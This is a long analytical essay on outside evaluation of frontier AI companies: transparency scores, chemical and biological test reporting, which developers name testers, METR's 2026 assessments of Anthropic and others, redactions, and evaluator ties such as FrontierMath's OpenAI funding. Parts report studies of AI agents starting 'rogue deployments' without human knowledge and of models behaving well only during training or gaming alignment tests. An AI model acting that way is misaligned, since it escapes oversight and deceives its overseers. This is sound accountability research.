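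The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 and made several of the old ones stricter. All 14 companies scored in 2024 had submitted reports on their own practices. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers searched public sources for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It is unclear how much of the fall such cases explain.

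The individual indicators are more useful here than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM provided the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because high capability scores help to sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the company in court.

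Two of the 100 indicators concern outside evaluators. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed whom they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. The indicator on evaluation before release also covers the terms of the analysis, such as who controls the release of results, and any payments between the developer and the evaluator.

Wan and colleagues disclose their own conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025. In a three-sentence note on the first page, they state that the scores were final by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that a co-author reviewed Klyman's contributions.

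### Reporting on chemical and biological tests

The audit card leaves the technical details of a test to more specialised guidance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, provides some of that guidance for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison point such as human experts, and interpretation of the results. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some depend on whether people or software graded the answers.

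In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, but the best results on a single test were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

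Their examples show how an accurate figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling, which hid the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how that choice might affect the result.

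Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or the ability to plan.

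None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what result would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues think security, commercial value and the risk of leaking test questions into training data may explain some of these gaps. They suggest that a developer could print one question with the pathogen's name removed, and could show the full elicitation method to an independent party, who would then confirm publicly that it followed good practice. Secrecy is a weaker reason for not stating what result would have changed the conclusion, since Anthropic already publishes a threshold for each benchmark. But this criterion is hard to meet because developers weigh many results together and may not know in advance which combination would change their minds.

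Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped to write STREAM, so they were scoring companies' reports against their own standard. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment and accept that other people might score some items differently. Their overall impression is that reports have become more detailed. However, STREAM has no criterion for disclosing who selected or paid the evaluators, so a developer could meet all of its criteria and still leave that out.

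### Which developers name their outside testers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published more recent information in July 2026 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index records outside testing before release at nine developers, based on public documents and on survey answers from five of the companies, with a cut-off date of 3 June.

| Developer and model | Outside testers on record | Access on record |
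|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release versions, with the full chain of thought for some tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Early and near-final versions, some without refusal training; at most two to three weeks of continuous access |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Relevant filters off; at most two to three weeks |
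| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte and four others | Version without refusal training or filters |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | None |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None; the company said it had commissioned no such tests | None |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | None |

Four of the nine developers therefore have named testers on record. They include Google and Meta, neither of which had disclosed its contracted risk evaluators in the Transparency Index a year earlier. This looks like progress, but a company may have given the institute names that it left out of its system card. xAI seems not to have changed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had earlier noted that the company reported commissioning outside tests without naming the testers.

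Apollo Research is named as a tester in three rows of the table, but a reader would also need to know what each company allowed it to do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that short or limited access can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

The institute also looked for any mention of a developer hiring outsiders to verify its own dangerous-capability tests and its interpretation of them, and found none for any of the nine models. This gap is significant because developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and classified 68% as internal, so even perfect documentation of outside testing would cover less than a third of them.

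### Claude Opus 4.7 under the nine headings

The scores below are this reference's own. They use the audit card's headings and Staufer and colleagues' scale of 0 to 2, and are based on the Future of Life Institute's summary of the outside testing of Claude Opus 4.7. The summary may omit details in Anthropic's system card, and some of its information may come from the company's survey answers. Anthropic has since released newer models.

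| Heading | What is on record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications, assumptions, limitations | The institute did not collect this information | No score |
| Who | UK AISI, with nothing on the testers' expertise | 1 |
| What | Cybersecurity and signs of misalignment, in pre-release versions | 1 |
| How | Open-ended testing and audits of behaviour, with and without reasoning | 1 |
| Access | Pre-release model and full chain of thought; no figures for time or computing power | 1 |
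| Integrity | The evaluator may publish after company review and possible redaction; nothing on financial or commercial ties | 1 |
| Review | Anthropic's own summary of the main findings; no sign of an independent check | 1 |

The six points average 1.00 per heading, compared with 0.79 for the same six headings in the sample of 20 reports. The scores are higher than those of Anthropic's card for Claude 3 under access and integrity, where that card scored zero, and the same under the other four headings. This is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only one model, judged from a summary.

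The disclosure in the integrity entry is minimal. Readers learn that Anthropic could ask for redactions before UK AISI published, but not whether it asked for any or what they covered. Payment by the developer is less of a worry with UK AISI than with a private firm because it is a government body, but readers have to infer that from its name.

Some evaluators have found short ways to disclose more. METR labels each entry in the list of evaluation reports accompanying its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 is labeled "Partnership", and a 2025 report on models from DeepSeek and Qwen is labeled "No company involvement". The labels omit the terms of the partnership, but they distinguish two very different kinds of audit. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the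 AI Evaluator Forum's proposed minimum conditions also cover pay that depends on the result and when evaluators should recuse themselves. An evaluator that meets such conditions could say so in a sentence.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

No heading on the audit card covers what the developer did about the auditors' findings. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of how developers had responded to such findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings.

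Most of these did not call for a response. Casper and colleagues classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a specific, proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding.

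They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. The researchers could document some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Developers gave no publicly documented response to 86% of the warnings, but they did not necessarily ignore them. A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as having given no response. The public record does not show which companies did this and which did nothing, so the Belfer Center paper limits its claim to what is publicly documented.

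Casper also co-wrote *Audit Cards* and the paper on auditing by Brundage and colleagues, so the three calls for more disclosure are not independent. The Belfer Center analysis proposes a different remedy from the other two. After comparing AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problems and verifying the fixes. Developers would have to complete these procedures after receiving an auditor's report, whereas now they can usually decide whether to reply.

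## METR's 2026 assessments and what companies let it publish

Staufer and colleagues scored seven outside reports, three of them from METR, and found nothing in any of them about selection, pay or contract terms. By 2026 METR was describing such terms at some length. That year it carried out two large assessments, one of four companies and one of Anthropic alone, with access to material that developers normally keep private. In both cases it told readers how much control the companies had over the text.

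### Four companies and one public report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected more robust ones to become plausible within months.

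METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report or to make METR change a conclusion. The companies received a near-final draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. METR describes these terms as a meaningful improvement, because under some earlier agreements it had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation at all.

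Controlling which facts are published still gives a company some influence over how convincing a conclusion looks. If a company had not let METR publish the share of its code written by agents, METR could still have concluded that agents do a great deal of the work there, but readers would have had to trust METR without seeing the figure.

The companies could also withdraw without any announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the four companies in the report are all the companies that started. METR offered this option to encourage companies to take part, and without it there might have been no report. But a company that disliked its private report could leave unnoticed, so the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to be missing. The option to leave quietly also gave companies some leverage while they took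 part.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that the companies removed nothing else.

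METR also left out some unflattering claims about the companies, saying they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Any careful author would drop such claims, but METR describes dropping unflattering ones in a passage about its need for good relations with companies, and it might have kept flattering claims with the same faults. Readers outside METR can't tell how many claims it left out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so the report is little help to readers who want to know which of the four has the best control over its agents. A commenter on METR's own post about the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", and these choices are consistent with that.

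Readers cannot easily fill the gaps by asking METR's staff. Under the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026, staff may use only public information when commenting on developers, and should avoid sweeping statements (for instance, that no company has anything close to a certain ability) except in official communications. They should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, because an outsider could work out by elimination what it does have access to. Inside METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename. Companies would probably share much less without rules like these, but the rules also leave fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

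Outsiders can check some of the evidence in the Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report*, a summary for its supporters of its work from March to June 2026, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, as well as system cards and other public sources. Outsiders can read the system cards and try similar tests on public models, but they cannot repeat the tests on internal models or investigate the incidents that companies reported to METR in private. METR itself had to rely partly on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Whether they did affects how far anyone can trust that reasoning as a record of what a model is doing.

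METR told its supporters that the report was the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, and that its access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That may well be right about the technical conclusion, but METR does include caveats about publication. They are in a footnote to the executive summary, where METR also writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

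### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers from its own models. These reviews are smaller, but they show how METR's terms changed during the year.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) published its review of that argument in May, agreeing with the conclusion but rejecting the case for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that the argument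 overlooked the danger that AI might speed up AI research substantially while people were still doing part of it.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. A reader who saw only METR's verdict would have missed its criticism of the evidence in Anthropic's report.

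METR published two versions of this review. The original covered Anthropic's report as METR had received it, and the updated one covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the original, and an appendix lists the differences. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their exchanges with developers over a draft, and METR's approach is a good example.

The next review had worse formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and after its comments the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review but less informative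 about METR's reviews in general, because the public might never have heard of a review that Anthropic vetoed.

Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because they had begun the work before Anthropic announced a new policy on outside evaluators. METR set out its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not itself publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

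The table compares the terms of four METR publications from 2026.

| Publication | What METR could examine | What the companies could do to the text | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, 19 May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Withhold or anonymise their own non-public information, or leave unannounced | Mentioned only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
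| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made none |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review of the automated R&D section, 5 November | The private version of the August risk report and other internal data | Redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |

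As METR's access to Anthropic grew, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept a right to redact. Anthropic used that right heavily once METR had seen more.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work on AI, a narrower question than the Frontier Risk Report addressed. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models may progress faster than its safeguards improve, or faster than governments can follow.

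METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which the team mostly used to analyse data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, even though its access was described as "employee-like".

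METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this figure highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so the team was apparently not unanimous.

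The published evidence for the estimate is mainly a benchmark index. The research group Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version (AECI). METR found that Anthropic's scores on AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its growth since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its progress look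 slower than it is when compared with theirs. METR also warned that Anthropic's models were nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, and that it was unclear how far progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to other work.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic told METR there were "signs of life" in this area.

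In a one-sentence summary, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR also disclosed a gap in the assessment that readers could not otherwise have known about. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic cannot have been reacting to an unwelcome one, though it may have had a good idea of what the check would show. A developer that says it takes safety seriously would benefit from outside confirmation of how it divides its computing power.

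### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment without METR's agreement. In return, under the approach METR published in October, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. If METR disclosed only that there were redactions, a reader would not know whether Anthropic had removed an employee's name or the main evidence for a conclusion.

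METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could discuss included the growth in AECI scores, the ranges under different methods, its estimate of AI's share and some general remarks from the interviews. It could also name the broad kinds of data it had examined. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR lists measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in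 each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the table, the evidence that METR saw but could not describe publicly consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The intermediate measures are presumably signs of progress that appear before anyone runs benchmarks on the finished model. If so, they would help answer the objection that AECI reflects tuning to tests, because a company has less reason to tune a number it never advertises.

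Algorithmic progress is the improvement a developer gets from better methods when computing power stays the same. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, so better methods are an obvious candidate. Estimates of algorithmic progress would test that explanation directly. A rival would also want these estimates most, especially if they revealed which methods had worked.

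Bottlenecks matter most to whether the acceleration continues. For instance, faster coding may not speed up research for long if experiments have to wait for computing power. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming conclusion in the assessment, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of it. Readers therefore cannot see which bottlenecks METR considered, check how it ruled them out, or tell whether it missed any.

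Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Publishing training methods could speed up every other developer, so people who worry about companies racing to build more powerful AI have cause to want those methods kept secret. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot separate the two motives. The company's October announcement had named commercial sensitivity as a reason for keeping some information private. An arbitrator of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could have decided for each passage whether a rival would learn anything useful. Under the terms METR had, Anthropic made that decision alone. METR could object, but it noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

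METR said it could not always describe a redaction clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, but it promised that the table and the notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. This is a stronger assurance than the one in the Frontier Risk Report, where METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant and removed other supporting details without saying so.

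The redacted evidence may not make the case stronger. Mowshowitz argues that it does, and that the public figures are only the case METR was allowed to make. METR's statement that the redacted evidence was the most informative supports this reading. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Additional readers would be especially valuable here, because someone outside both organisations might favour an interpretation that neither had considered.

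### The August risk report in two versions

METR's second document, published on 5 November, shows more clearly what redaction can hide. In August Anthropic had released a public risk report and kept a fuller version private, later sharing it with METR. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also stated there that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...".

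Anthropic was less sure in the private version that the factor was below two. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

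The public sentence was true, since the company's best estimate was below two. But someone who read only that sentence could reasonably have concluded that the speed-up was 1.4 or 1.5 and that the company was confident it was well below two. The missing qualification would have corrected both impressions. It probably would not have helped a competitor, because knowing that the speed-up might be above two reveals nothing about how to train a model. Anthropic evidently came to accept this, since it had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review but let the comparison appear.

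The difference mattered under Anthropic's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

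METR's later figures do not show that Anthropic's August sentence was wrong. If the pace of improvement has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Applying the same 80% to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.6. This arithmetic is rough, and the speed of research is not the rate at which models improve. But it suggests that nobody, including Anthropic, could say with confidence in August whether the company's figure was above or below two, and the public version gave no sign of that doubt.

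Only someone with both versions could have noticed that the public report was missing a sentence, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to point it out. The qualification reached the public, in less than three months, because an outsider was allowed to compare the texts. This is probably the best argument in METR's 2026 work for giving evaluators access to internal documents, even on terms that let the company redact what they write.

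### Checking the estimate from outside

A sceptical reader who tried to reproduce METR's main figure from public benchmark scores would probably get a different answer. Mowshowitz points out that one can argue from released models alone that Anthropic's progress jumped with a model called Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of internal models. Adding the recent internal scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. A failed attempt to reproduce the figure would therefore be weak evidence that METR was wrong.

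Part of the estimate will become easier to check. When Anthropic releases a model that was internal in October, outsiders can run the same benchmarks and see whether the scores fit the trend. The released version may differ from the one METR's data covered, and Anthropic may never release some internal models. Even a perfect match would confirm only the pace of improvement, not how much of it AI had caused. METR's figure of 80% is a judgement based largely on material that nobody else can read.

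Outsiders also depend on Anthropic's records, as METR did. Anthropic designed its own version of the index and supplied the scores of its unreleased models. There is no sign that it altered any scores, and fifteen interviews would have given METR some chance to notice if the data conflicted with what staff said. But METR did not have free access to the unreleased models, so the scores are not METR's own measurements.

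There is some indirect evidence that the redacted material was persuasive. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds have usually seen something that surprised them, but readers cannot judge whether the redacted material justified the change.

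METR disclosed a good deal about the circumstances of the audit, including its dates, staffing and data sources, the lack of payment, Anthropic's rights over the text, the cancelled check, and a job offer from Anthropic that one team member had declined. Anthropic's announcement confirms some of the arrangement. Under the audit card, the November assessment would probably earn points for access and integrity, the headings where the twenty earlier reports did worst. But most of its best evidence is missing, so an assessment can score well on the card even when readers cannot check its central claim.

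Brundage and colleagues want the public to rely on auditors' conclusions, as investors do with audited accounts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay written about six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this can work for AI yet. Financial auditors apply settled standards to standardised claims, but AI companies do not make claims about risk in a form that anyone can cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. For example, companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on those tests. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if people have to rely on opaque judgement.

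This objection applies with some force to the November assessment. METR had to decide how to weigh ambiguous evidence about a new question, and other researchers could have learned from its reasoning or shown that it was poor. The objection is weaker when only individual numbers are redacted. Anthropic could have withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress and still let METR explain what kinds of bottleneck it had considered and what would have changed its mind, provided the explanation didn't reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

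### Requests for the full text

On 27 November 2026 a UK parliamentary committee requested the unredacted report. Earlier that month Mowshowitz had endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. He proposed that Congress obtain the full report and whatever else the company and its chief executive know. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he preferred a heavily redacted report to none and did not think METR should have refused Anthropic's terms.

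A British parliamentary committee has little power to compel an American company or non-profit to hand over documents held in California, so its request would be easier to decline than a subpoena from Congress. Parliamentary committees also normally publish the evidence they receive, which Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent. The committee could offer to read the material in confidence and consult its own specialists. It could then tell the public whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, without publishing that evidence.

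## Evaluators' ties to the companies they test

When readers cannot see an evaluator's evidence, how far they trust the evaluator depends partly on its ties to the developer. Two disputes have arisen over such ties. One was about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose sponsor, OpenAI, was not named until the day it announced a result on the benchmark. The other was about the outside evaluators that Anthropic chose in autumn 2026. Many of their ties were already public, and people disagreed about whether evaluators with such ties were independent.

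### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of unpublished problems so hard that, according to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a score of just over 25%. The jump seemed more convincing because Epoch was keeping the problems secret, which was supposed to stop developers from training their models on them.

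OpenAI had paid for the problems in Epoch's benchmark, but the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention the company. The fifth version, released the day OpenAI announced o3, thanked it for its "support in creating the benchmark", which readers could have taken to mean advice or free use of its models. Epoch did not confirm that OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions until January 2025, after one of Epoch's contractors had complained on the web forum LessWrong.

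According to the contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, to prevent leaks the mathematicians who wrote the problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors. The contractor also wrote that they had not been systematically told who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but had not named it. The contractor believed that even some people named as authors on the paper had not known about OpenAI's funding.

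Commenters on the post disagreed about which part of this mattered. One thought the undisclosed funding was fairly minor but came to see the access as serious, because Epoch had presented the benchmark as something no developer could practise on. Another objected to the concealment but not to the funding or the access. Some contributors had probably hoped to give the public early warning of dangerous abilities, and might have refused to write problems that a developer could use to improve its models.

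Besiroglu wrote at first that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing" the source of the money and OpenAI's access, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a more exact account. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it before the o3 announcement. But the agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why Epoch took about six weeks to name OpenAI publicly, but not why many contributors weren't told about the sponsorship.

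Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted this in writing, and some pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by scoring many small experimental models on the problems and keeping the methods that worked best. A promise about training would not cover this. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. If true, that would answer the objection, but outsiders had no way to check it.

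Epoch's main safeguard was a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The set was not ready when Besiroglu cited it. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for the o3 score until it had run its own test. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate. Fifty problems also allow only a rough check. A model that solved 12 of them would score 24%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%. That interval rules out a true score of 2%, but it is too wide to show whether access to the other problems had added a few points.

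Epoch now states on its website that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems, and it specifies which solutions OpenAI can see. Epoch may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also discloses that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot version and that OpenAI has commissioned a further set of harder problems. It has promised to publicise sponsorship and data access without being asked, and to tell contributors about both before they start work. Its account omits the price and the verbal agreement about training. A LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

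Epoch could have avoided most of this dispute by stating in one sentence of its November paper that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could see most of the answers. Readers would then have known to wait for the held-out test, although the disclosure would not have made the o3 score any more reliable.

### Anthropic's criteria and its choice of Accenture and SecureBio

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. They would check that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. On 15 October, a few weeks after signing a White House accord on outside auditing, Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

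In the same announcement, Anthropic said it looks for evaluators with expertise in testing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only during training. Evaluators also need to be independent, which Anthropic takes to mean that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. People can disagree about what counts as dependence. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so any evaluator who works inside Anthropic relies on it operationally to some extent.

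The AI Evaluator Forum had published a stricter list a month earlier, in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that a developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or offer any reward that depends on its findings. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. The Forum's members, including METR, are evaluators themselves, so they have some interest in rules that would keep out large consultancies, though the rules may still be sensible.

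Accenture appears to have the most trouble meeting these conditions. On 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's defence is that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet.

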